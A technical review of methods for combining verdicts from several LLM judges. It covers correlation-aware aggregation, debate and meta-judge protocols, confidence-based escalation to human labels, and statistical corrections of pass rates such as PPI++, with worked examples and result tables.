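| fail, pass, fail | 1.80% | 37.96% | 95% | over 99% |
| fail, pass, pass | 0.48% | 0.02% | 4% | 97% |
| pass, fail, fail | 0.03% | 4.28% | 99% | 88% |
| pass, fail, pass | 90.99% | 23.42% | 20% | 5% |
| pass, pass, fail | 0.02% | 0.33% | 94% | 99% |
| pass, pass, pass | 0.47% | 0.01% | 3% | 52% |

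Suppose judge 1 fails an output and judges 2 and 3 pass it. The method that assumes independence multiplies the probabilities of the three verdicts. Judge 1 fails 8.5% of bad outputs, judge 2 passes 2.8% of them and judge 3 passes 98.0%. For good outputs the figures are 72.0%, 38.3% and 25.5%.

bad: 0.085 × 0.028 × 0.980 = 0.0023

good: 0.720 × 0.383 × 0.255 = 0.070

These votes therefore seem about 30 times as likely for a good output as for a bad one, which makes the output good with probability 97%. But the table shows that they occur on 0.48% of bad outputs and 0.02% of good ones, so the true probability is 4%. The 97% estimate is wrong even though it uses the correct error rates for each judge.

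The two rules show where the error comes from:

assuming independence: 5.28 − 3.32 × J₁ + 3.08 × J₂ − 4.95 × J₃

correct: 5.17 − 0.26 × J₁ − 2.13 × J₂ − 6.27 × J₃

Judge 1 loses most of its weight because its vote adds little to judge 3's. Judge 2's weight changes sign because a pass from judge 2 is evidence for a good output on its own, but evidence for a bad one once judge 3's vote is known. Among outputs that judge 3 passes, judge 2 passes 0.97% of the bad ones and 0.13% of the good ones. Among those that judge 3 fails, judge 2 passes 90% of the bad ones and 51% of the good ones.

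In this example, the links between judges are the same for good and bad outputs, so the correct rule is still a weighted vote. Balasubramanian and colleagues also give an example in which the links differ, and assuming that the judges are independent reverses the answer there too.

The reversal affects only about one output in 400. Over all eight sets of votes, assuming independence lowers accuracy from 86.2% to 83.8%. The panel is also unusual, because judges 1 and 3 pass most bad outputs and fail most good ones.

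But the researchers also prove that the problem can persist when every judge is better than chance, however large the panel. In their proof, nearly all the judges vote the same way on a good output, usually to pass it but sometimes to fail it. On a bad output, a smaller majority votes to fail. When nearly all the judges fail an output, a rule that assumes independence labels it bad with high confidence. The best rule labels it good, because the judges are nearly unanimous only on good outputs. If half of the outputs are good and the judges fail 20% of those together, the error rate of the rule that assumes independence stays near 10% as the panel grows, while the best rule's approaches zero.

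### The Ising model's results

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested the model with six judges: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-OSS-120b, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1. The judges decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a news summary was correct. The table gives the average accuracy over 20 random splits of the data.

| Rule | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
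|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Weighted vote assuming independence | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Ising model, same links for both labels | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Ising model, different links for each label | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

The full model beat the weighted vote by 7 to 8 points. On relevance and toxicity, the version with the same links for both labels achieved most of that gain. That version is itself a weighted vote, so much of the improvement came from better weights. The pair terms added 2 to 4 points.

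The models learned from 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled outputs per task, more than many evaluations contain. The researchers don't report how accurate each judge was alone. If Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, was right on 90% of the relevance questions by itself, the evaluator would gain nothing from the other five judges or the model.

### Kohli's case against better aggregation

Kohli is much less hopeful. Nine judges were worth only about two independent ones in that study, and accuracy fell well short of what a simulated panel with independent errors achieved. Kohli tested whether better weights could close this gap:

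| Rule | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Votes weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Weights based on error correlations | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Simulated independent panel | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

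Kohli concludes that established methods close at most 11% of the gap. That figure comes from Dawid–Skene on AlphaNLI, where accuracy rose by 0.8 points out of a possible 7.6. It excludes weights based on error correlations, which Kohli considered unstable. They closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a majority vote on AlphaNLI.

Those weights are lower for judges that repeat one another's errors. Suppose judges A and B have an error correlation of 0.8, and each has a correlation of 0.2 with judge C. The weights that minimise the variance of the average error are about 27% for A, 27% for B and 47% for C. This calculation ignores how accurate each judge is, so it can give a lot of weight to a poor judge whose errors differ from the others'. Kohli needed labels to estimate both the correlations and the judges' accuracy for the accuracy-weighted vote.

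These tests are good evidence that the standard weights barely help such a panel. Kohli also argues that no weighting could extract a third independent vote from it. But the effective number of judges describes an average, so it doesn't limit a rule based on pairs. In the earlier example, two judges that were useless by themselves were right 75% of the time together.

A firmer limit comes from the MNLI items on which all nine judges gave the same wrong label. A rule based only on the votes can't tell these items from those on which the judges unanimously gave that label and were right. But at least one judge was right on 949 of the 1,000 items, so a better rule could in principle correct many of the panel's other errors.

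Kohli didn't run CARE, but argues that methods like it face the same limit because judges from the same company were only slightly more correlated than judges from different companies. This objection is weak, because CARE doesn't take companies into account and looks for any influence that spreads across the panel. The real danger for CARE is a bias that all the judges have in the same proportion to their sensitivity to quality, because no weighting can remove it. Kohli's data don't show how much of the overlap is of this kind.

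The Ising results seem to contradict Kohli's conclusion, but the two studies used different tasks. Three of the six judges in the Ising tests were also on Kohli's panel, so the difference in results may be due more to the tasks than to the judges.

### CARE in an independent test

Ahn ran CARE on the same random panels as AGORA. The table shows how far CARE's rank correlation with human scores was above or below that of each of two simple rules. In each cell, the first number is for samples of 50 outputs and the second for the full dataset.

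| Compared with | SummEval | Topical-Chat | WMT22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.000 / +0.016 | −0.014 / +0.006 | −0.005 / +0.003 |
| Trimmed mean | −0.018 / +0.001 | −0.017 / +0.004 | −0.003 / −0.001 |

CARE beat the plain mean on all three full datasets, but on samples of 50 outputs it tied once and lost twice. Dropping the highest and lowest scores before averaging worked about as well as CARE on the full datasets and better on the small samples. Even Dawid–Skene, which assumes that judges err independently, did slightly better than CARE on all three full datasets.

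These gains are far smaller than those in the original CARE paper, but Ahn's test differed from the original in three ways. Ahn ran CARE with its default setting instead of tuning it on labels. The panels had five judges instead of 11 to 20. Five judges have only ten pairwise correlations, and describing two hidden influences already takes ten loadings, so almost no information is left for finding direct links. Ahn also measured rank correlation, which ignores whether a panel is too strict or too lenient overall, instead of the average distance from human scores, which includes it. Ahn's results are a fair guide for an evaluator with five judges and no labels, but they don't show how CARE would do on a large panel.

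### A test that could decide the question

The most direct test would be to run CARE-Tensor and the Ising model on the votes Kohli collected for AlphaNLI and RewardBench. Both tasks have two possible labels, so neither method would need to be extended. Each method should be run once with settings fixed in advance and once with settings tuned on, say, 150 labelled items. The comparison should include a plain majority vote and the judge most accurate on the same 150 items, since an evaluator with those labels could use that judge alone.

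A researcher could also estimate how much information the votes contain by fitting a rule to half of the items, using their labels, and testing it on the other half. The rule would have one weight for each judge and one for each pair of judges, so nine judges would need 45 weights and a constant. The Ising model's rule has the same form, but the model has to learn it without labels. If the rule fitted with labels can't beat the best judge, the Ising model is unlikely to do so, and the evaluator needs different judges or more human labels. If it can, the researcher could then measure how close the label-free methods come to it.

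Until someone runs such a test, the case for these methods is strongest with ten or more judges and thousands of outputs. An evaluator can check whether one is needed by fitting a model with links between judges and a model without them, then comparing how well each predicts held-out votes. With CARE, it is also worth checking whether scores on the supposed quality factor rise with output length. A strong correlation could mean that longer outputs really are better, or that the factor partly measures length. People can settle which by labelling the quality of a few long and short outputs that CARE scored similarly.

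## Letting judges debate or review one another

The methods described so far combine verdicts that judges reached separately. An evaluator can also let judges read one another's reasons before the final verdict, or have another model review what they wrote. Evaluators hope that judges will point out mistakes that others missed.

### Discussion and a second vote

The basic protocol has three steps:

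1. Each judge grades the output without seeing the other verdicts.
2. Each judge reads the others' verdicts and reasons, either in turn or all at once, and grades the output again.
3. After one or more such rounds, the evaluator takes a majority vote or an average.

Suppose a customer asks what an $80 coat costs with 25% off and then a further 20% off the reduced price. The right answer is $48, but the output gives $44. Judges A and B fail it without showing a calculation. Judge C passes it and explains confidently that 25% and 20% add up to 45%, which takes $36 off the price.

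| Stage | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate verdicts | fail | fail | pass | fail (right) |
| A reads the others' reasons | pass | fail | pass | pass (wrong) |
| B reads the others' reasons | pass | pass | pass | pass (wrong) |

Judge A accepts C's calculation and changes its verdict to a pass. Judge B then sees two passes against its own fail and switches too. The correct two-to-one vote is now a wrong unanimous one, which looks more reliable.

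If B had written out the calculation ($80 × 0.75 × 0.80 = $48), C might have switched instead. The same calculation could also rescue a panel on which only B was right. Whether discussion helps overall depends on how often each of these things happens:

change in accuracy = share of wrong majorities × rate at which discussion corrects them − share of right majorities × rate at which discussion reverses them

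If a panel's majority verdict is right on 90 of 100 outputs, a discussion that corrects three of the ten errors but reverses three of the 90 right verdicts leaves accuracy unchanged. To improve accuracy, discussion must therefore correct a much larger share of the wrong majority verdicts than it reverses of the right ones.

### Judges with different roles

An early system for discussion among judges came from Chan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ChatEval*. Each judge had a different role, such as a member of the public or a critic, but all judges on a panel used the same model. The researchers tried three ways of running the discussion:

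- the judges spoke in turn, each reading everything said so far;
- all judges wrote at once and read the others' messages before the next round;
- all judges wrote at once, and another model summarised each round for them.

The judges didn't have to agree. A majority vote settled comparisons, and an average settled scores.

On 80 open-ended questions, two ChatGPT judges speaking in turn agreed with the human majority 60.0% of the time, compared with 53.8% for one judge, a gain of five questions. With GPT-4, agreement rose from 61.3% to 63.8%, a gain of two questions. FairEval, a method without discussion, had reached 62.5% with GPT-4, only one question fewer than the two judges. When both ChatGPT judges had the same role, agreement was 53.8%, the same as for one judge. With three judges, speaking in turn gave 60% agreement and the other two formats gave 55%. Longer discussions brought no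 clear improvement.

The survey *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) describes more adversarial arrangements. In one, a critic argues against the verdict, and in another, a grader, a critic and a defender divide the work.

### Advocates before a separate judge

Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2024), in *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, separate arguing from judging:

1. Advocates argue for each of two answers. In the one-round version, three advocates per answer write their arguments at the same time. In the longer version, one advocate per answer responds to its opponent over several rounds.
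2. A judge scores the arguments on criteria such as relevance, accuracy and reasoning. In the longer version, the advocates use this feedback to revise their arguments. The debate stops when the gap between the scores settles or the budget runs out.
3. Jurors with different personas, such as a retired ethics professor and a technology entrepreneur, read the anonymised transcript and vote. The judge's scores break ties.

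GPT-4-Turbo played every role. On MT-Bench, D3 agreed with people much more often than a single judge did:

| Method | Agreement with people | Tokens per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 72.5% | 850 |
| ChatEval | 78.2% | 2,800 |
| D3, one round | 85.1% | 3,050 |
| D3, several rounds | 86.3% | 4,650 |

The arguments themselves may have contributed nothing. When Harrasse and colleagues reduced the jury to one juror without a persona, agreement was 72.5%, the same as for the plain single judge. Five jurors without personas reached 81.3%, and adding personas raised that to 85.1%, so most of the gain came from having five votes.

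Even the gain from five votes is surprisingly large. Five jurors with independent errors, each right 72.5% of the time, would reach 86.8%, so these jurors must have shared few errors, even though they all ran on the same model. Repeated verdicts from one judge gained far less in the studies described earlier. Harrasse and colleagues also report 80.6% agreement on objective tasks and 80.9% on subjective ones, which is hard to reconcile with 85.1% overall. D3 needs an independent replication that includes a comparison with five votes and no advocates.

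An advocate can at least be instructed to give the judge something to check. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), each debater defends an assigned verdict on a response. It is instructed to propose tests that would settle the matter, supported by quotations, and to accept valid points from its opponent. The judge sees the argument but not the debater's private reasoning.

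Judges can also be biased when they assess advocates' arguments. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that judges favoured longer arguments, even when those arguments were less persuasive, and answers in certain positions. Weaker judges became less accurate as debates went on.

### Whether debate makes bias worse

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, tested four older models in debates between a judge and a critic. The judge compared two answers, the critic objected, and the judge could then revise its verdict. This continued for three rounds. The researchers changed the prompt in four ways and counted how often the final verdict stayed the same. These are averages over their nine pairings of judge and critic on MT-Bench:

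| Change to the prompt | No debate | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the two answers | 79% | 70% | 71% |
| Lengthen one answer | 73% | 65% | 66% |
| Say that most people prefer one answer | 75% | 71% | 71% |
| Ask the judge to reason first | 82% | 71% | 72% |

Consistency fell in every pairing after the first round, and further rounds did little to restore it. Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias. But their measure counts every changed verdict, whatever the cause, and they encouraged the critic to disagree with the judge, which could make verdicts less repeatable even when the prompt stays the same. Running each debate twice with the same prompt would separate the two explanations.

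Ma and colleagues got better results with a critic that had no position bias, because its internals had been altered so that the order of the answers could not affect it. Few evaluators can make such a change. After three rounds with this critic, 83% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts stayed the same when the answers were swapped, compared with 79% when it judged alone.

### A model that reviews the first verdicts

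A reviewing model, or meta-judge, reads judgements that several judges wrote separately. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, it either selected the best judgement or wrote its own verdict. The researchers shuffled the judgements so that their order would not favour any judge.

Reviewing was more stable than debate. With GPT-4o-mini reviewing four judgements, 82% of verdicts on MT-Bench stayed the same after a swap, whether it selected a judgement or wrote its own. Over all four changes to the prompt, reviewed verdicts were slightly less consistent than a single judge's, typically by no more than two percentage points. Reviewing only two judgements worked worse than reviewing more. An evaluator who pays for four judgements and a review therefore gets about the same consistency as from one judge, and would need a gain in accuracy to justify the cost.

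*Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges* (2025) has several meta-judges score each judgement and filters out those with low scores. In a test on 350 judgements, the ones that remained were more accurate than the unfiltered set. But an evaluator usually needs a verdict on every output, so another judge or a person must grade any output whose judgement the filter rejects.

### Agreement without persuasion

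Discussion can also remove the disagreement that warns an evaluator of a possible error. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) had seven judges from seven companies decide whether programs were correct. They voted separately, then went through three rounds in which each judge saw the other six verdicts and up to 400 characters of each judge's reasons. The right answers came from an extensive set of tests.

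On the 291 programs for which every reply was readable, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round of discussion and 99.3% after three. The majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. Discussion corrected two of the panel's 24 errors and introduced none. But 16 of the original errors had been split votes, which an evaluator could have sent for checking. After three rounds, all 22 remaining errors were unanimous.

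When judges changed their verdicts in the first round, they moved towards the majority they had seen 96.3% of the time. The majority was right on 160 of the 176 programs that had divided the panel, so these changes usually corrected the individual judge. They did not improve the panel's verdict, which was already right on those 160 programs.

To find out what made the judges agree, Shu repeated the first round under other conditions, on 280 programs:

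| What judges saw before voting again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| Nothing (first, separate vote) | 43.2% |
| A request to look again, with no other verdicts | 83.6% |
| Random verdicts with standard reasons | 78.2% |
| The other judges' real verdicts, without reasons | 89.6% |
| The other judges' real verdicts and reasons | 93.9% |

Much of the agreement appeared without any exchange, because the judges converged when they looked again. Seeing the real verdicts raised agreement by six points, and seeing the reasons raised it by another 4.3. When judges saw random verdicts instead, 89.5% of their changes were towards the random majority. One judge that had correctly found a bug withdrew its objection and cited the majority's opinion. Longer excerpts might have given good arguments more influence.

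The judges in Shu's study couldn't see which model had written which verdict. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) proposes hiding identities because models in a debate usually follow their peers more than they stick to their own answers. Shu's results suggest that hiding names doesn't stop judges from following a majority.

Shu's 291 programs were easier than average. The other 309 dropped out because at least one judge gave an unreadable reply, and the judges had disagreed about those programs far more often. One judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in most of the failures, but the same pattern appeared when Shu removed that judge from the panel.

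### The July 2026 debate experiment

Unreadable replies are a more serious problem in the debate experiment in Yang, Hou and Yang's July 2026 study of changing judges. They paired judges for up to three rounds of rebuttals on LLMBar, the output pairs built to mislead a judge, and compared accuracy after the first round with accuracy at the end.

| Pair | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B and GLM-5.1 | +0.317 |
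| Qwen3 1.7B and MiniMax-M2.7 | +0.305 |
| Qwen3 1.7B and mimo-v2-pro | +0.289 |
| Qwen3 4B and GLM-5.1 | +0.243 |
| Judges of one family, or two of the strongest judges | +0.005 to +0.050 |

These gains are large for the pairs of a weak and a strong judge, but nobody can tell how much came from discussion. If the software couldn't read a judge's first-round reply, it recorded a vote for output A. If it couldn't read a later reply, it kept the judge's previous verdict. It didn't save the replies or record which ones it couldn't read.

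Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time, but the software can't read its first reply in 40 of 100 comparisons and records those as votes for A. The 60 readable replies contain 48 correct verdicts, and the 40 votes for A are right about half the time, so the recorded accuracy is about 68%. If the software can read every reply in the second round, recorded accuracy rises by 12 points to 80%, even if the debate changed none of the judge's verdicts. Yang, Hou and Yang therefore treat their results as a reason to keep better logs, not as an estimate of what discussion adds.

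Even if discussion caused the whole gain, the evaluator would have scored slightly higher without the weak judge. Qwen3 4B and GLM-5.1 together scored 0.897 after discussion, while GLM-5.1 alone scores 0.900 on the same benchmark. A weak judge can improve a great deal by copying a strong one, so a debate is useful only if it scores higher than its strongest member would alone.

Laddha and colleagues made that comparison with small judges that checked answers against a reference. Three judges criticised and revised one another's verdicts for up to five rounds, stopping when they all agreed. No debate beat its strongest member:

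- Three copies of Qwen3-4B at different temperatures were right 87.04% of the time, compared with 87.81% for one copy alone.
- The best debate between different models reached 84.52%, which was 3.29 points below its strongest member.

Laddha and colleagues suggest that a right-or-wrong verdict gives judges little to discuss, so a confident mistake can spread from one judge to another.

### Debate and voting at equal cost

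Three judges that debate for three rounds produce nine replies, so a fair comparison is with a plain vote over nine replies. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) made this comparison with 23 small models that answered questions instead of grading outputs. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 percentage points on school mathematics (GSM8K), 6.6 on a broad knowledge test (MMLU) and 5.7 on common-sense questions, but it had no advantage over a majority vote of nine separate answers from the same model. The comparison still favored debate, which used more compute because each later round must also process a growing transcript. In a separate test of mixed teams, average accuracy rose from 84.6% after one round to 87.2% after two, with no further gain up to five.

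*Debate or Vote* (2025) likewise concludes that majority voting accounts for most of the gains credited to debate. Across seven question sets, voting alone raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 72.1% to 76.9%. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate beat voting only slightly on average, because many of its wins and losses cancelled out.

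Some evidence from judging supports debate. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, report that debate was more accurate than a majority vote across a range of benchmarks and models, including tasks with images. They argue that a vote can fail even when some judges have the right answer, which is true of any panel where those judges are in the minority. Their method reduces computation by stopping the debate once the pattern of verdicts has settled. Results from question answering may also not carry over to grading, because one judge can miss a fault that another could easily point out. But Shu's panel and Laddha and colleagues' small judges were also grading, and they gained little or lost accuracy.

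### When interaction is worth paying for

For routine pass-or-fail grading, the first choice should be the strongest available judge, and the second should be separate votes from several judges. Discussion is most likely to help when a judge can give the others evidence they can check, such as a quotation from the source or an input that makes a program fail. If the evaluator can get that evidence directly, for example by running the program, it is simpler to put it in every judge's prompt and let them grade separately.

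Having judges discuss only the outputs they disagree on avoids most of the extra calls that discussion requires. *Statistical Scouting* describes an earlier method that uses debate only for low-confidence cases. Three judges grading 1,000 outputs make 3,000 calls, and two rounds of discussion on every output bring the total to 9,000. If the judges disagree on 200 outputs, discussing only those brings the total to 4,200. The judges also don't revisit unanimous verdicts, where none of them has a dissenting argument to offer.

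Before adopting a protocol, the evaluator should test it on labelled outputs, as they would an extra judge, and compare it with a vote in which the judges work separately on the same budget, and with the strongest judge alone. The evaluator should also save every verdict given before the discussion and use them to identify doubtful outputs to send for checking. When Shu replaced one judge's vote with the result of a partial set of tests, this corrected two of the panel's wrong verdicts before the discussion and none afterwards.

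## Using human labels to escalate cases and correct the final score

After the judges have graded every output, an evaluator can use human labels in two ways. In escalation, people replace the verdicts that are most likely to be wrong. In correction, people label a sample of outputs, and the evaluator uses those labels to estimate how far off the judges' average score is and adjust it. Correction is enough if only the overall pass rate matters, but escalation is important when individual verdicts have consequences, such as deciding which replies reach a customer.

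### Accepting only confident verdicts

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, worked out how to choose the confidence level above which an evaluator can accept a judge's pairwise verdicts. The evaluator sets a target, such as 90% agreement with the human majority, and needs a few hundred labelled comparisons:

1. Run the judge on the labelled comparisons and record its confidence in each verdict, from 0 to 1.
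2. Start with a high threshold and count the errors among the verdicts that reach it.
3. From that count, calculate an upper limit on the true error rate. The usual choice is a limit that the true rate exceeds in at most 10% of samples.
4. If the limit is within the target, lower the threshold and repeat. Otherwise stop and keep the last threshold that passed.

Suppose the judge has a confidence of at least 0.9 on 200 labelled comparisons and is wrong on 10 of them. The observed error rate is 5% and the upper limit is about 7.6%, so the threshold passes. Lowering it to 0.8 adds another 100 comparisons, 17 of them wrong. The observed rate is now 9%, which is still within the target, but the upper limit of 11.5% is not, so the evaluator keeps 0.9.

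The method is dependable because it uses an upper limit on the error rate. When Jung and colleagues used the observed error rate alone, GPT-4's accepted verdicts met a 90% target in only 47.5% of 1,000 random splits of the data.

The method guarantees that

P(verdict matches the human majority | confidence ≥ threshold) ≥ 1 − α

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here α is the error rate that the evaluator tolerates, and δ is the risk of drawing an unlucky labelled sample, 10% in these experiments.

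The guarantee doesn't require a good measure of confidence, but with a poor one the evaluator can accept few verdicts. GPT-4's own probabilities were far too high. On AlpacaEval, a set of general chatbot requests, they differed from its rate of agreement with people by an average of 21.7 percentage points. Jung and colleagues instead gave the judge a few examples of one annotator's preferences and asked it to predict that annotator's choice. They repeated this for up to five annotators and averaged the probabilities. This method, Simulated Annotators, reduced the gap to 9.5 points. Examples with random labels reduced it to 11.3, so most of the improvement on this dataset came from averaging over several prompts rather than from imitating real people.

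To save money, the evaluator can start with a cheap judge and pass only its doubtful cases to a stronger one. Jung and colleagues used Mistral 7B, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4, each with its own confidence threshold. They gave no verdict on comparisons where none of the three models met its threshold.

| Dataset | Target agreement | Comparisons with an accepted verdict | Runs that met the target | GPT-4's share of accepted verdicts |
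|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries) | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 43.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 17.5% |
| Auto-J (chatbot replies, ties allowed) | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% | 28.9% |

When GPT-4 judged every comparison, it reached only about 78% agreement on Chatbot Arena and 63% on Auto-J. However, the Chatbot Arena result in the table needed five simulated annotators per judge, which cost 2.8 times as much as one GPT-4 call per comparison. With one simulated annotator, the judges still covered 60.9% of comparisons, at about two thirds the cost of GPT-4 alone. All three judges are old, so current ones should cover more.

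### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee covers the average over all accepted verdicts, so it can hold even when the judge does badly on one kind of output. If a judge is wrong on 5% of 900 ordinary questions and 40% of 100 medical ones, its overall error rate is 8.5%, which meets a 90% target even though the medical verdicts are too unreliable to use. An evaluator who cares about a particular group of questions needs a separate threshold for it.

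The labelled comparisons must also come from the same source as the new ones. To test what happens when they don't, Jung and colleagues calibrated their method on outputs from some chatbots and used it to grade outputs from others. The method still met its targets in more than 90% of runs, although coverage fell to 55.4% at the 85% target. This result is reassuring about new chatbots but is little evidence about a new language or subject. A new judge or prompt always needs a new threshold.

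The guarantee also offers no protection against mistakes that people and judges share.

Someone still has to grade the cases that the judges declined, because leaving them out would produce a score for only the easier comparisons. These cases are harder for people too. On Chatbot Arena, an average of 81.5% of annotators chose the majority answer on declined comparisons, compared with 90.2% on accepted ones. One person's label may therefore not be enough to settle an escalated case.

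### Disagreement within a panel

The share of judges who support the majority verdict gives a measure of confidence without any extra judging. Kohli considers this signal unreliable because judges make the same mistakes, but most errors were still on items that divided the panel. Kohli's nine-judge panel made 280 errors on 1,000 MNLI items. About 29 were among the 319 unanimous verdicts, and the other 251 or so were among the 681 divided items, an error rate of 37%. If people graded every divided item, they would see about 90% of the errors, but they would have to label 68% of the items.

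*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* shows that even a near-unanimous panel can be wrong, so the evaluator should use labelled items to set the vote-share threshold, following the same four steps. Kohli's panel made 29 errors in 319 unanimous verdicts, which puts the upper limit on the error rate for those verdicts at 11.5%. Even at the strictest threshold, unanimity, the panel would therefore miss a 90% target, though it would meet an 85% target. An evaluator with enough labels can try both vote share and a single judge's confidence, and use whichever accepts more verdicts at the same target.

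### Correcting the pass rate

Escalation leaves the errors among accepted verdicts in place. If the evaluator only needs a pass rate, the judge's sensitivity and specificity are enough to remove the effect of its errors. The observed rate is, as before, sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate). Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

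Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% passes 40% of a system's outputs. The true share of good outputs is (0.40 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.70, or 28.6%. Out of 1,000 outputs, the judge would pass 257 of the 286 good ones and 143 of the 714 bad ones, which gives the observed pass rate of 40%.

This judge overrates systems when fewer than two thirds of their outputs are good and underrates them when more are. The formula, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, comes from a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. It also works for a panel if the evaluator measures the sensitivity and specificity of the panel's final verdict.

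### Why the interval must widen

The evaluator only has estimates of the two error rates, and their uncertainty carries over to the corrected score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate θ:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate on n outputs, q₁ is the sensitivity, measured on m₁ good outputs, and q₀ is the specificity, measured on m₀ bad ones. The denominator is the square of Youden's J, so a weak judge inflates the error from all three sources.

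Suppose the 40% comes from 10,000 outputs, and people have labelled another 210 chosen at random from the same source. They found 60 good outputs, of which the judge passed 54, and 150 bad ones, of which it failed 120. If the evaluator treated these error rates as exact, the 95% interval would be 28.6% plus or minus 1.4 percentage points. Including all three terms widens it to plus or minus 7.4 points. Having the judge grade unlimited extra outputs would only reduce that to 7.2, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the human-labelled sample.

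Lee and colleagues make slight adjustments for small samples. In simulations with 200 labels, their intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw score almost never did.

They also show how to divide the labels between good and bad outputs. For this judge, the best ratio is about 2.1 bad outputs for every good one. An evaluator can aim for that ratio by drawing on outputs whose quality is already known. Picking outputs because the judge gave them a failing grade would make the judge seem better at catching bad outputs than it is.

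In this example the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge, because the 210 human labels alone also give 28.6%, with a margin of only 6.1 points. According to Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs must be right at least 85% of the time before this correction can beat using the same labels directly. At 90% accuracy, the correction helps only if the true rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons, including Claude Opus 4.6, was good enough for the correction to help, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval.

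### Prediction-powered inference

The correction formula uses the labelled outputs only to measure the judge's error rates. It ignores what a random sample also shows directly, which is how many outputs are good. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) makes use of that information. It takes the judge's average on the unlabelled outputs and adds the average difference between human label and verdict on the labelled ones:

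estimate = judge's average + average of (human label − judge's verdict)

In the example, the judge wrongly failed 6 of the 210 labelled outputs and wrongly passed 30. The average difference is (6 − 30) / 210, or −11.4 points. Subtracting 11.4 points from 40% again gives 28.6%.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human average and uses the judge only to adjust it:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled outputs − judge's average on labelled outputs)

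If λ is 1, this is ordinary PPI, and if λ is 0, it ignores the judge. The evaluator chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance, about 0.58 here. All the methods can be compared on the same data:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw pass rate | 40.0% | ±1.0 |
| Correction for sensitivity and specificity | 28.6% | ±7.4 |
| 210 human labels alone | 28.6% | ±6.1 |
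| PPI | 28.6% | ±5.5 |
| PPI++ | 28.6% | ±4.7 |

The raw score has the narrowest margin and is the only one that is wrong.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that PPI has a smaller variance than the correction formula in large samples unless the judge is perfect. For pass-or-fail verdicts, no method with the same assumptions can beat PPI++. They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using 10% of the votes as labels and GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 as the judge. The 90% intervals for the win rate averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with the correction formula.

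Those results show that PPI++ is the best of the three, but they don't show that the judges were useful. Each test had only about 41 to 49 labels, and the standard formula gives intervals of roughly 24 to 26 points from that many labels without the judges' verdicts. Youden's J was between 0.14 and 0.46, so the verdicts could add little information to the labels.

Lee and colleagues still prefer the correction formula because it works when the labelled sample has a different share of good outputs than the outputs being scored. If the evaluator reuses an old labelled set in which half the outputs are good, the same judge would overrate that set by only 5 points. PPI would then turn 40% into 35%, while the correction formula would still give 28.6%. PPI++ is therefore the better choice when people label a random sample of the outputs being scored, while the correction formula suits labels from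 elsewhere if the judge's error rates are the same there.

### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove a limit on all such methods. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, an unlimited number of verdicts can make the labels worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many. In the example ρ² is 0.417, so the factor is at most 1.71. PPI++ nearly reaches it, because its margin of 4.7 points is what about 355 human labels would give without a judge.

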